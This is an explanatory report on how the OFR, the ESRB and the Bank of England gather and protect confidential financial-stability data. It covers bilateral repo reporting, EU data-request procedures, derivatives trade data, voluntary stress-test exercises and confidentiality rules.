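On 27 June 2025, three days before the new date, the OFR added a waiver through its *Limited Waiver Policy for Certain NCCBR Category 2 Reporters*. It covers companies in the second group that would have to report for the first time but have already been below the threshold for at least two quarters. If such a company states in writing that it does not expect to reach the threshold again, the OFR will not pursue it for failing to report. Each company can use the waiver once. Without it, a company that had borrowed heavily for a single quarter might have had to build a reporting system even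 after its borrowing had fallen below the threshold.

### What the data have shown

The bilateral market turned out to be worth about $5 trillion a day, whereas the OFR had assumed about $2 trillion in 2022. The trade publication Risk.net headlined its story *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*. That is a fair comparison with the 2022 estimate, though the two figures do not cover quite the same loans. Most of the repo that the second group added is in foreign currencies. The OFR also found that the whole repo market, at $12.6 trillion, was only about $700 billion larger than previous estimates. Since regulators already had detailed records for the other parts, their most recent estimate of the bilateral part was probably above $4 trillion before the new data.

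The names of the borrowers and lenders are more useful than the total. Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues (2026), in *Who Participates in Repo?*, traced cash through the market in the second half of 2025. Money market funds lent $2.9 trillion and borrowed nothing. Hedge funds borrowed $1.8 trillion more than they lent, mostly in the bilateral market. Dealers stood between them, borrowing from money market funds in tri-party repo and lending to hedge funds bilaterally. Before December 2024, regulators could follow the cash from the money market funds to the dealers but could not see where much of it went next.

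Loans between firms in the same group, which several firms had wanted to leave out, came to $2.1 trillion, a sixth of the market. Three-quarters of this was in the bilateral part, and the world's largest banks accounted for most of it. In *Affiliate Repo*, Cenicola and colleagues gave a practical reason to track such loans. In late 2024, unusual internal loans in the tri-party market lowered an average interest rate that the OFR publishes, and the office had to remove them from its calculation. Lehman Brothers had relied heavily on internal transfers, which added to the legal disputes after it failed.

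The mandatory data also showed that the pilot had overstated how common zero-haircut repo was. The OFR's *Are Zero-Haircut Repos as Common as Advertised?* (2025) reports that from January to May 2025, 56 percent of outstanding bilateral repo had no haircut, or 42 percent excluding loans within the same corporate group. The OFR compared these figures with the pilot's 70 percent, but the pilot's figure covered only loans against Treasuries. The new figure for those loans is just over 60 percent, so the pilot overstated the practice by less than the OFR's comparison suggests.

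Most hedge fund repo, 65 percent, still had zero haircuts. The shares of repo with zero haircuts barely changed during the market turmoil of April 2025, a pattern that could not have been seen in three days of volunteered data. It is still unknown how much of this lending has no other protection.

In August 2026 the OFR used the data to check how far the market had moved towards central clearing. The SEC had by then postponed its clearing requirement to 2027. The requirement applies mainly to fixed-term loans between unrelated firms that are secured by Treasuries. In *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026*, the OFR reported that 37 percent of these loans were not centrally cleared. The cleared share had risen to 72 percent at the end of 2025, then fallen to about 62 percent.

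The largest banks caused most of the decline. One of their capital charges depends partly on their year-end balance sheets, and they can reduce it by clearing more repo. They cleared 55 percent of their Treasury repo in December and about 45 percent afterwards, while smaller banks and other firms kept increasing the share they cleared. A regulator who saw only the December figure would have thought the market much closer to ready than it was.

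### Is the collection still running in full?

The OFR kept collecting repo data after it first announced the 2026 staff cuts, but the published evidence does not show that it still collects all of it. In March 2026 the OFR told staff to expect layoffs within weeks that would leave it with about 64 percent fewer people than in January 2025, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). The data behind the August finding run to 23 April 2026, so reports were still arriving around the time the layoffs were due. The OFR wrote in August that its repo collections would continue, and its 2027 budget paper, the Treasury Department's *Office of Financial Research*, still lists collecting data for FSOC among its activities.

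Firms have to send their files regardless of how many people work at the OFR, but someone has to find the errors and get them corrected. The budget paper provides for 72 staff, down from 189 in the 2025 financial year, and cuts spending on the technology centre from $38.6 million to $20.6 million over two years. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, the OFR has promised to "maintain core operations within budget". Neither the budget paper nor the August finding gives the number of firms now reporting or the number of people checking their files.

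## How does the ESRB get data without power over firms?

The ESRB asks other public authorities for the data they hold, since it has no power to issue anything like the OFR's repo rule. Since 2014 it has also had access to records of derivatives trades that a separate EU law requires firms to file. If nobody collects the data, the ESRB can only recommend that somebody start collecting it.

### One request, step by step

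Suppose the ESRB wants to know how much each of ten large banks has lent against office buildings. Article 15 of Regulation 1092/2010 governs the request. In the consolidated text published by the European Union, in force since 10 November 2025, the steps are:

1. The ESRB checks the statistics that the EU's statistical offices and central banks already produce. These might give a total for a country's banks, but not for each bank.
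2. It asks the European Supervisory Authority (ESA) concerned, which for banks is the European Banking Authority (EBA). As a rule, it may ask only for data in aggregate form.
3. If the EBA does not have the data or does not supply them in time, the ESRB may ask the central banks, the national supervisors or the national statistics offices.
4. If the data are still unavailable, it may ask the member state concerned.

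Because this request names individual banks, the ESRB must also explain why data on them are systemically relevant and why it needs the data given the state of the market. It might argue that office prices are falling and that these ten banks hold most of the loans.

The ESRB must also consult the EBA before sending the request. If the EBA thinks the request is unjustified or disproportionate, it returns the request and asks for more justification. Once the ESRB provides this, the authorities that receive the request must hand over the data. This wording allows the EBA to delay a request but not to block it permanently.

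An authority only has to give the ESRB information to which it has "legal access". If no supervisor has ever required banks to report office loans separately from other property loans, there may be nothing to hand over. The ESRB could argue that a supervisor has legal access to any figure it has the power to demand, but it has no way to make an unwilling supervisor accept this.

None of the four steps applies to private firms, and the regulation provides no sanction for an authority that fails to answer. The Commission can take a member state to court for breaking EU law, but the ESRB cannot.

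Article 15, however, obliges the ESAs, the central banks, the Commission, the national supervisors and the national statistics offices to give the ESRB all the information it needs for its tasks, in accordance with EU law. The OFR has no equivalent right against American regulators, but it has stronger powers than the ESRB to get data from firms.

### The Commission's review of 2014

In its first years, the ESRB needed more approvals to request data than Article 15 alone suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2014), part of a review of the ESRB, describes the procedure the ESRB adopted in September 2011. The ESAs sent aggregate data every quarter, which covered most of what the ESRB needed. For anything else, staff of the ESRB, the ECB and the ESAs first looked for existing data. A proposed request then went to the ESRB's Steering Committee and then to the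 General Board. If the request concerned named firms, the relevant ESA also had to find it justified and proportionate.

A request to the EBA could therefore need the EBA's agreement three times. EBA staff might examine it in a working group on data, the EBA's chair would vote on it in the General Board, and the EBA would then apply its own test. Central banks similarly approved requests twice, first through their governors on the General Board and then through a committee of central bank statisticians.

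The Commission called the process slow and "overly burdensome" and concluded that the delays made it harder for the ESRB to issue timely warnings. It traced the duplication to national supervisors, who had been reluctant to share data on individual firms. A November 2011 agreement between the ESRB and the ESAs had helped a little. It provided for encrypted files and computers cut off from the main network, which made the ESAs more confident about sending firm-level data.

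The Commission has a vote on the General Board, so it was partly reviewing its own work. But the ESRB's own review and the responses to a public consultation also supported the criticism. The Commission did not propose giving the ESRB power over firms. It thought aggregate data mattered most for a body concerned with the whole system, and the law, in its view, already allowed access to firm-level data where necessary. When Parliament and the Council amended the regulation in 2019, they kept the ESAs' right to send a request back.

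### Reading derivatives trades directly

For derivatives, the ESRB needs none of these approvals. The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) of 2012 requires any company or other legal entity in the EU that enters into a derivatives contract to report it to a trade repository, a company that stores such records. The repositories must give the ESRB "direct and immediate access" to the details it needs, under a provision reproduced in *Article 81 Transparency and data availability*, from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the ESA for securities markets. Only the ESRB and ESMA can see all the trades, according to *Shedding light on dark markets* (Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues, 2016), the first analysis of the EU-wide data. National authorities can see only the trades that concern their own jurisdictions.

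Some private companies supply data directly to the ESRB. But these companies keep records of trades, and the ESRB cannot make them or the traders record anything the law does not already require.

Reporting began in February 2014, two years after the law, so the EU moved much faster than the OFR did with bilateral repo. EU lawmakers themselves had required firms to report, to carry out a commitment that G20 leaders made in September 2009. The ESRB did not have to draft a rule or defend it against the industry, but it also did not choose which market was covered or when reporting began.

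The reports were far more detailed than the ESRB could easily use. Firms had to provide about 85 items on each trade, more than twice as many as under the OFR's repo rule. By the end of 2015, the six repositories had processed 27 billion records. Each repository had its own formats, and the largest, DTCC, sent regulators more than 40 files a day. The repositories had to pass on each day's new and changed trades, but the law did not require a list of all outstanding contracts, which is crucial for judging who owes what to whom. Many fields were blank at first, but fewer were left blank after the repositories introduced automatic checks in December 2014.

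Abad and colleagues therefore used only DTCC's data, mostly from a single day in November 2015. They found that insurers, pension funds and hedge funds were generally using credit default swaps to buy protection, not to sell it as AIG had before the crisis.

They also found that the interest rate derivatives of insurers and pension funds lost value when interest rates rose. They explained this as ordinary hedging, since these institutions have promised payments far into the future and those promises become cheaper to meet when rates rise. In 2022 the same kind of position caused trouble in Britain when rates rose fast. Pension funds sold government bonds to raise cash to cover losses on their derivatives, and the sales pushed bond prices down further. The 2016 analysis had shown that the funds' derivatives would lose value when rates rose, but not whether the funds had enough cash to cover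 the losses.

In 2017 the ECB and the ESRB's secretariat built a joint computer system to process the reports. The ECB says the system handles more than 80 million observations a day.

### What the ESRB did with the trades

In September 2025 the ESRB (2025) listed seven episodes that it and its member institutions had used transaction data to follow. The episodes include the market turmoil of March 2020, the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021, and the market swings after the American tariff announcements of 2025.

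The fullest account concerns the European energy crisis of 2021 and 2022. Energy companies use futures, which are derivatives traded on exchanges, to fix prices in advance. When the price moves against one side of the contract, the clearing house demands cash, called margin, from that side. Gas and power prices swung sharply during the crisis, and the companies suddenly owed large sums in margin. Some borrowed from banks, while others closed much of their position, often within hours.

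Records of what each company held at the end of the day showed its general strategy, and records of individual trades showed when it was selling. Because both parties to a trade must report it, the ESRB could also find gaps and errors in the clearing houses' reports. Its Steering Committee received key indicators every day.

The ESRB had a reason to present this record favourably, because ESMA was looking for ways to cut the cost of reporting and the ESRB wanted to keep the data intact. In all seven cases it cited, the ESRB used the data to trace trouble already under way, not to spot it in advance. That is still an improvement on September 2008, when officials could not trace the crisis day by day.

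ESMA's consultation also showed how little control the ESRB has over its best data. Some in the industry had argued that reports on individual exchange trades were unnecessary, because a firm's risk depends on what it holds at the end of the day. The ESRB answered that margin calls depend on what happens during the day, and that end-of-day figures would have hidden the energy companies' rush to sell. It also defended requiring both sides of a trade to report it, whereas the OFR had designed its repo rule to limit double reporting.

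The ESRB complained that firms had supplied little hard evidence of their costs, much as the OFR had found with repo. It suggested that much of the expense came from the firms' own outdated systems. As a concession, it proposed that they report derivatives only under EMIR, and no longer also under the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation. But it could only make its case to ESMA, which was preparing a report for the Commission. An agency with its own reporting rule, like the OFR, could have decided the matter itself.

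The ESRB has similar access to reports on repo and securities loans under a 2015 EU regulation, but these too have limits. In its annual report for 2025, the ESRB described a joint study with the ECB on the links between banks and other financial firms. Bank lending to hedge funds through repo had more than doubled in four years, and many of those funds were based outside the euro area and active in dollar markets. The study combined several detailed datasets, but its coverage of other countries was restricted and it had little information on the balance sheets of firms other than banks. The study also mentioned "fragmented data access" and suggested a central mechanism for sharing data.

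### Property data that nobody had collected

Commercial property, such as offices, shops and warehouses, had no database of this kind. National figures on prices and rents were often missing or used different definitions, so the ESRB could not properly compare risks across countries. It tried to close the gaps in data on both housing and commercial property with its *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 31 October 2016* (2016), which called on national authorities to monitor a common set of indicators, using common definitions.

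The work went slowly. In the *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 21 March 2019* (2019), the General Board reported progress but extended several deadlines because some authorities were still looking for data sources, setting up reporting systems and dealing with confidentiality rules. Final reports on commercial property became due at the end of 2021. Authorities that lacked information on the buildings themselves, rather than the loans against them, had until 31 December 2025.

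Part of the difficulty was agreeing on what to count. The ESRB changed its definitions in 2019 to bring them closer to those in the ECB's database of individual loans. Under the new definitions, a flat let to tenants is residential property if a private person owns it and commercial property if a company does. Without a shared rule, two countries with identical buildings could report markets of different sizes.

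The ESRB also asked the Commission, whose statistical office is Eurostat, for a law requiring countries to produce five indicators on commercial buildings: prices, rents, rental yields (rent as a share of a building's value), vacancy rates and construction starts. The ESRB could only recommend that national statistics offices supply this data, but the law would legally oblige them to do so.

The Commission had not proposed the law by the end of 2023, when its final report was due. The ESRB (2025) still graded it "fully compliant" in February 2025. It calculated the grade by giving equal weight to the two parts of the request, which were to propose the law and to develop statistical methods.

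The assessors graded the Commission "fully compliant", with an average score of 0.906 against a threshold of 0.90. It scored 1 for the statistical methods and 0.8125 for the law. The score for the law combined 0.75 for content, which counted for three-quarters, with full marks for acting proportionately and for reporting back, which counted for an eighth each. On content alone, the average would have been 0.875, one grade lower. The assessors added that the ESRB should reassess compliance once there was a proposal.

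A 2023 Eurostat survey found that most countries had not started work on rental yields or vacancy rates. The draft law that followed omits both. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a draft negotiating position from October, explains that data sources were too few and too poor, and acknowledges that the gaps "hamper the mandate of the ESRB". Nine years after the recommendation, member states were still settling their position on a law that would supply three of the five indicators.

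Power over firms would have solved only part of this problem. The OFR's experience shows that a binding rule can make firms use the same format, which would have helped with data on property loans. But many of the missing figures concern buildings, whose owners and tenants are mostly not financial firms, so even a European body with the OFR's powers would have had to get those figures from someone else. An OFR-style order could, however, reach many non-bank lenders. In its 2025 annual report, the ESRB still noted significant gaps in data on private credit and other non-bank loans to commercial property.

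The ESRB used the same method for foreign bank branches, some of which are also outside the OFR's powers. In September 2019 it recommended that authorities exchange information on branches whose head office is in another country. More than six years later, it was still assessing compliance in its *Summary Compliance Report* (2026).

### New rules on sharing between authorities

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2088*, which took effect on 10 November 2025, added ten paragraphs to Article 15. Its main purpose is to spare firms from reporting the same information to several authorities. Most of the new duties concern what the ESRB must give to others rather than what it can demand.

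To continue the earlier example, suppose the ESRB has received the figures on the ten banks' office loans from the EBA. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that plans how to wind up failing banks, wants them too. The ESRB must share them if three conditions hold:

- The information comes from the application of EU law.
- The ESRB obtained it from one of the authorities on a list in the regulation, which includes the ESAs, national supervisors and the ECB as bank supervisor.
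- The Single Resolution Board names a provision of EU law that entitles it to get the information from the banks or from another authority on the list.

The ESRB then has to tell the EBA that it has passed the figures on. For regular exchanges, one notice is enough. No notice is required if the ESRB has made the data anonymous or aggregated them enough to protect confidential information. The same rules apply to data that the ESRB has checked or otherwise processed, so another authority can benefit from its corrections.

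Trade repositories are companies and are not on the list, so the new duty does not appear to cover the ESRB's derivatives data, though EMIR has its own rules on who may see that data. If the new paragraphs conflict with a more specific EU law on exchanging information, that law prevails.

The regulation gives similar duties to the ESAs, the Single Resolution Board, the ECB as bank supervisor and the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. They should also generally ask one another for data before asking firms. This resembles the OFR's duty to use existing data first, but the EU version allows for urgent cases, and an authority may go straight to firms if asking another authority would jeopardise its work.

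The ESRB gains less from the new rules than the others do. An authority can request only data it is already entitled to, so the rules do not widen what the ESRB may request. The new duty to share data also does not apply to national supervisors, whose reluctance the Commission had identified in 2014. The European Parliament's *Amending certain financial services and investment support Regulations* (2025), a summary of the law, describes their participation as voluntary. The older duty in Article 15 still requires them to give the ESRB what it needs. The new regulation also lets the ESRB give researchers access to anonymised data if the authority that first obtained the data agrees.

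The ESRB may gain more from a report it must now write. By 11 November 2027 it must tell the Commission about every obstacle in the laws for particular financial sectors that prevents it from exchanging information with other authorities or entities. It may also point out reporting requirements that are obsolete or duplicate one another. The Commission must then propose changes to the law "where appropriate", so it may propose none. The ESAs, with the ESRB and others, are also to prepare a feasibility study of a single reporting system for the whole EU financial sector by 11 November 2030.

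## How much can a regulator learn from voluntary cooperation?

A regulator can learn from firms that cooperate voluntarily how they expect to behave in a crisis, which records of past trades cannot show. The OFR's repo data cover past loans, but not whether a lender would refuse the next one. The Bank of England asked banks about this in an exercise that ran from 2023 to 2024, and found that many funds were counting on loans that no bank intended to make. In December 2025 it began a second exercise, on private equity and private credit. Both are voluntary, although UK law lets the authorities demand information from many of the firms involved.

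The Bank calls these exercises system-wide exploratory scenarios. It uses them to study how firms of many kinds would react to the same shock and how their reactions would affect one another, whereas an ordinary stress test checks whether a particular bank would survive.

### A two-week crisis on paper

The Bank ran the 2023 exercise with three regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, supervises banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees markets and fund managers, and the Pensions Regulator oversees workplace pension schemes.

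Around 50 firms took part, according to the Bank of England's final report (2024). They included banks such as Barclays, insurers, two clearing houses and many firms the Bank does not supervise, such as pension schemes and hedge fund managers, including Citadel. The participants accounted for more than 60 percent of trading in gilts, which are UK government bonds, and the participating banks accounted for about 74 percent of all banks' gilt repo.

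The imaginary crisis lasted ten business days. Geopolitical tension pushed gilt yields up by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the real crisis of 2022. The extra interest that companies pay to borrow in sterling rose by 1.3 points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. Each firm started from its real balance sheet of 31 October 2023 and received a daily narrative with paths for about 40 market prices. The exercise then ran as follows:

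1. Funds, insurers and pension schemes worked out their losses day by day and explained what they would do. Banks reported how they would treat these clients. Everyone estimated the margin that they would pay to or receive from the others.
2. The Bank compared the answers from both sides of each relationship and corrected some errors with the firms. It then added the answers up and scaled them to the whole market.
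3. The Bank told participants what it had found, worsened the scenario to reflect their combined reactions, and asked whether they would now act differently.

The scaling needed a good deal of judgement. Most pension schemes had not taken part, so the Bank estimated their behaviour from the Pensions Regulator's data and from conversations with the industry.

### Loans that no bank intended to make

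Non-bank firms faced margin calls of about £94 billion, nearly all of which fell on insurers, pension schemes and liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. Pension schemes use LDI funds to protect themselves against changes in interest rates, partly with borrowed money. These funds had been at the centre of the 2022 crisis.

More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo borrowing as a way to raise cash urgently. The banks' answers implied that over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. So more than one in six of all the fund managers had a plan for emergency cash that would have failed in at least one fund. Banks had the money to lend, but after the hedge fund's default most did not want to take more risk on their clients.

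A fund's list of cash sources and a bank's caution would each have looked sensible to a supervisor who read only one of the plans. In this scenario the mismatch did little damage, because funds wanted little extra repo and a few willing banks could supply most of it. In a harsher scenario, a fund that could not borrow might have had to sell gilts while their price was falling.

Firms were also wrong about initial margin, the deposit a clearing house takes against possible future losses. The median bank or other direct member of a clearing house expected an increase nine times as large as the clearing house did. Members had extrapolated from past crises, such as March 2020, when initial margin rose by 40 percent worldwide. But the clearing houses' models already included those crises, so the new shock raised the initial margin they required by less than 5 percent. The mistake made firms too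 cautious this time, but the same method could leave them short of cash after several calm years.

In the corporate bond market, too many firms planned to sell at once. LDI funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild their reserves, and many large schemes had agreed in advance to raise such money by selling corporate bonds, whatever the price. Insurers and banks wanted to sell too. Banks were willing to buy and hold only about £4 billion of the bonds, and five banks accounted for 85 percent of that. About £3 billion of sell orders found no buyer. When the Bank lowered prices further in the second round, £2 billion of orders still had no buyer.

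Gilts held up better. Funds and pension schemes sold £4.7 billion of them, compared with £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. Even so, these sales used up 70 percent of what banks would take on without charging more. Another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

After the exercise, the Pensions Regulator planned to explore whether better data on schemes' intended sales could help them see when they were all relying on selling the same bonds. The OFR's voluntary pilots had also helped prepare a permanent data collection.

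### How quickly the answers went out of date

In October 2023 hedge funds as a group lent more cash against gilts than they borrowed. By November 2024, when the Bank published its report, they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock in October 2024, combined with a 10 percent cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could cause up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, which would have more than doubled the total in the exercise.

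The Bank spotted the change in its regular data on sterling money markets, not in the volunteers' answers. The answers had shown how firms would react, but the Bank needed current data to know how much those firms would have to sell.

The Bank of England cautioned that the results were a better guide to behaviour than to the exact effects of a real shock. The two-week scenario was too short for a recession to cause losses on bank loans. The sample was also skewed towards large firms. Most banks said they would protect their larger and preferred clients if they had to cut lending, so smaller funds would probably find it harder to borrow than the exercise suggested.

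Another weakness is that firms were describing what they would do, and a bank has a reason to sound careful when answering its own supervisor. The Bank checked answers against its own models and asked firms to explain why they would act differently than in past crises. These checks can expose an implausible answer, but only a real crisis would show whether a bank refused the loan. The Bank thought that in a real crisis, banks' decision makers might be more cautious about buying bonds than their answers implied.

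### Private equity and private credit

Private equity funds buy companies, often with borrowed money, and private credit funds lend to companies directly. Together they have grown from $3 trillion to around $11 trillion worldwide in a decade. Companies backed by private equity owe up to 15 percent of UK corporate debt and employ more than two million people in the UK, according to the Bank of England. These markets have not been through a severe recession at their present size, and nobody has full data on how funds, banks and investors depend on one another.

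The exercise on these markets has 46 participants. Seventeen are private equity and private credit managers, such as Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, and the rest include banks, insurers and pension schemes. In the first phase, which gathered data, the 17 managers supplied information on 520 investments, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *BoE weighs easing capital rules as stress test gathers pace* (2026).

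On 19 June 2026 the Bank of England sent out the scenario, a five-year global recession that starts with disrupted supply chains and expensive energy. UK output falls by 4 percent, inflation and the Bank's interest rate each peak at 7 percent, and UK share prices fall by 35 percent. The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) lists the behaviour the Bank hopes to learn about, including whether lenders would extend loans that companies could not repay on time, and whether lenders, investors and owners would disagree about a company's value. They could disagree because these assets, unlike shares on a stock exchange, have no daily market price.

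The exercise was still under way in October 2026, when the Bank of England was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank scheduled first-round findings for later in 2026 and the final report for 2027. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, still included private credit among the vulnerabilities that concerned the Bank.

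### Who could have been ordered to answer?

The Bank "cannot compel participation" because it does not regulate private equity or investment funds, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*, which relayed a Reuters report. But the PRA can compel many of these firms to provide information under two sections of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Section 165 applies to authorised firms, which have permission to carry on regulated business in the UK. Section 165A, set out in *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, applies to several other groups if the information may be relevant to UK financial stability.

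| Who | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, insurers and other authorised firms | Section 165 | The regulator or the Bank reasonably needs the information |
| Managers of investment funds | Section 165A, and section 165 if authorised | The fund holds financial instruments that trade in the UK or that a UK body issued |
| Pension schemes and other investors | Section 165A | They have an interest in the assets of such a fund |
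| Firms that provide services to authorised firms | Section 165A | The service, or its failure, would be likely to pose a serious threat to UK financial stability |
| Others | Section 165A | They are connected to someone in the groups above, or the Treasury has added them by order |

The Bank supervises clearing houses under separate rules.

A fund can qualify under section 165A even if it is based abroad, because the condition concerns what it owns. A foreign private equity fund that holds shares in a British company could therefore qualify, though the PRA might struggle to enforce a notice against a manager with no business in the UK. The OFR, by contrast, can order only American companies to report. A fund that only makes private loans might not qualify under section 165A, since an ordinary loan may not count as a financial instrument. The power is also hard to use on the companies that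 funds own, unless those companies are connected to someone on the list.

The rule on services is also wider than the OFR's powers, which do not cover large cloud providers or developers of general-purpose AI models. If many British banks came to depend on one developer's model, the PRA could order the developer to provide information, but only if it considered a failure likely to pose a serious threat to the financial system. The PRA could ask only about matters relevant to financial stability.

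The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) treats section 165A as a reserve power, which it intends to use for information it cannot get from firms' regular reports, other authorities or its other powers (*The financial stability information power*, 2014). Except in urgent cases, the PRA first gives the firm its reasons and lets the firm object. It can also collect information for the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank's macroprudential committee. Voluntary requests also have a legal basis, because section 250 of the Banking Act 2009 requires the PRA to collect information relevant to stability by using its powers "or in any other way" (*Part 7 Miscellaneous*, 2023).

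An order might not have produced the same results. The PRA could demand a fund's written plan for raising cash, and the Act lets it require proof that the information is accurate. It is less clear that the PRA could make a firm model an imaginary recession, discuss the results and then revise its answers. Compulsion works better for collecting existing facts, such as what a bank has lent. *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* (Bailey, 2026) uses the Bank's 2025 stress test of banks to put UK banks' exposure to private market funds and to heavily indebted companies with private equity owners at £173 billion. That figure does not show whether the owners would rescue their companies in a recession.

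### Why firms took part, and what they could hold back

The Bank made it fairly safe for firms to take part. It promised to publish only combined results, with no commercially sensitive information, and it did not judge individual firms. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and private credit managers, stressed both points to its members. Participants also helped shape the scenario and could learn how their lenders and investors might behave, which they could not have found out alone.

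The industry also had an interest in making its case. When the Bank published the recession scenario, AIMA's *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) described the exercise as a chance to build "a stronger evidence base" on how private markets behave under stress. Alternative Credit Investor's *Private markets giants to contribute to BoE stress test* (2025) had reported at the launch that a managing director at the rating agency Moody's considered the added transparency good for credit. Firms that expect the evidence to favour them have a reason to supply it, but also to give reassuring answers.

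A firm could decline to take part. The 17 managers account for only about a third of UK private equity buyouts and half of private credit lending to companies, whereas the 2023 exercise covered over 90 percent of the market for LDI funds that borrow. The Bank's list of participants does not show who refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether the riskiest managers stayed away. A participant could also leave out an awkward detail. The Bank could ask again, and might notice if a lender's answer did not fit with those of other firms, but a private equity manager's valuation of its companies is harder to check against anyone else's.

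The work also costs firms money, which gives a regulator that depends on their goodwill another reason to keep its questions short. *Private credit firms draft in City advisers* (Lyon, 2026) reported that the Bank had let participants bring in outside advisers. Bailey wrote that the Bank had to be mindful of firms' constraints, and noted the government's target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25 percent.

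In January 2026 a House of Lords committee urged the government to ensure that the Bank had the power to collect data on the links between banks and private credit if needed. Because the exercise is voluntary, the committee also recommended that the government keep the Bank's powers under review, depending on the outcome. Private equity managers who provide little information may therefore strengthen the case for a law requiring them to provide more.

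## How is the confidential data protected, and who may use it?

The OFR and the ESRB must keep firms' data secret, though they may share them with other authorities on certain conditions. Outside researchers have little access. American courts may be able to order some disclosure, while EU law sets tighter limits on what officials may do with the data. Hackers are also a danger. In December 2024 the OFR was reportedly among several Treasury offices that Chinese government hackers had broken into.

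Unlike a firm that volunteers information, a firm under an OFR order cannot hold back whatever it fears might leak, so it depends on the law and the security of the OFR's computers to keep that information confidential.

### What the OFR may share and publish

*Transparency and Confidentiality in the Post Financial Crisis World* (Nazareth and Tahyar, 2011) explains why firms worry about these data. Rivals could use a firm's position data to copy its strategy. In a nervous market, disclosure could also start a run, so a leak might help cause a financial crisis.

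The U.S. Code requires the OFR, FSOC and FSOC's member agencies to keep the data they receive under this part of the Dodd-Frank Act confidential. Sections 153 and 154 add more specific rules:

- The OFR may not put confidential data in the reference databases it publishes.
- The director must keep the data secure and protect them against unauthorised disclosure.
- The OFR may share data with FSOC, its member agencies and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. These bodies must protect the data at least as well as the OFR does, and they need FSOC's permission to pass them on.
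- After consulting the member agencies, the OFR must release "certain data" to the industry and the public. The release must protect confidential business information, respect intellectual property and pose no significant threat to the financial system.

The SEC would need permission from FSOC, where it has one vote out of ten, to show a foreign regulator any repo records it received from the OFR. It could use the records itself without permission, because the U.S. Code has the OFR supply member agencies with data "as necessary to support their regulatory responsibilities". That wording does not limit the use to financial stability. The SEC might therefore consult a dealer's loan records when investigating that dealer, even though the dealer reported them so that the government could watch for crises.

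### Freedom of information, lawsuits and Congress

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Dodd-Frank Act applies this law, including its exemptions, to the data that firms send the OFR. Nazareth and Tahyar thought this left "an intolerable level of uncertainty", because a judge might decide that some of the data was not exempt.

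Two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act matter most. One protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the other protects reports prepared for agencies that regulate or supervise financial institutions. The OFR is not a regulator, so to use the second exemption it would have to argue that its data serve the agencies that are. An agency can normally choose whether to withhold an exempt record. Nazareth and Tahyar argued that the Dodd-Frank Act's duty of confidentiality may remove that choice and require the OFR to withhold anything an exemption covers.

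They preferred to have Congress or the regulators set the limits on disclosure, and cited a lawsuit in which the news company Bloomberg sought the names of banks that took emergency loans from the Federal Reserve during the crisis. The court's ruling alone would have meant immediate release of such data, but Congress chose a delay of one year, which the Federal Reserve can shorten. The Dodd-Frank Act sets no such timetable for the OFR's data, although trading data also become less sensitive with age.

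The Act protects legal privilege. If a bank gives the OFR its lawyer's confidential advice on a repo contract, it keeps whatever right it had to withhold that advice from others. But ordinary loan records usually aren't privileged, so someone suing the bank might subpoena them from the OFR. The OFR would then have to object on other grounds, for example that the request was irrelevant or too burdensome. Nazareth and Tahyar also saw disclosure to Congress as a risk.

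Both wrote before the OFR had collected any repo data, so their warnings were predictions. They were partners in the financial institutions group of a large law firm, and their clients had reason to want secrecy. Even so, they accepted that publishing aggregated data would serve the Act's purposes, as long as nobody could identify the source.

### A year's wait before a job in finance

An analyst who has seen individual firms' trades knows things that a hedge fund would pay for. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Financial Research established*, the Treasury must therefore bar such people from working for or advising any financial company for one year after they last had access. The Treasury's rule, in the Federal Register (2011), includes examples:

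- An analyst who last saw firms' data six months before leaving the OFR has to wait another six months.
- An analyst who saw only banking data cannot join a bank for a year, but gets a waiver to work in other parts of finance.
- A researcher who saw only aggregated or "masked" data can take any job at once. Masked data are data that someone has altered so that nobody can trace them to a particular company.
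- An analyst who last saw mutual funds' holdings six months earlier can also leave at once, if the funds have traded so much since then that the old data give nothing away.

Officials deciding on a waiver must consider whether it would make firms less willing to provide data, so the OFR has to care about firms' goodwill even though it has subpoena power.

Like the OFR's power to collect data, the bar covers only American companies, so it does not appear to stop an analyst from joining the New York branch of a foreign bank, though other ethics rules might. It also has no exception for layoffs, so an analyst who lost their job in the 2026 cuts after working on the repo data could have to stay out of American finance for up to a year.

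### Secrecy at the ESRB

Article 8 of Regulation 1092/2010 requires everyone who works or has worked for the ESRB or in connection with it, including staff of central banks and supervisors, to keep professional secrets. They may share confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual financial institution. The exceptions are for criminal law, for warnings and recommendations, and for the exchange of data between authorities.

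Article 8 also restricts how members may use what they learn. For example, a national central bank governor who receives information from ESMA through the ESRB may use it for the ESRB's work, but needs ESMA's explicit agreement to use it for the central bank's own duties. The Dodd-Frank Act places no such restriction on the SEC in the repo example.

The European rules on employment are looser. Members of the General Board may not hold a position in the financial industry while they serve, but the regulation sets no waiting period before they can take one afterwards. The institutions that employ them would have to set any such period.

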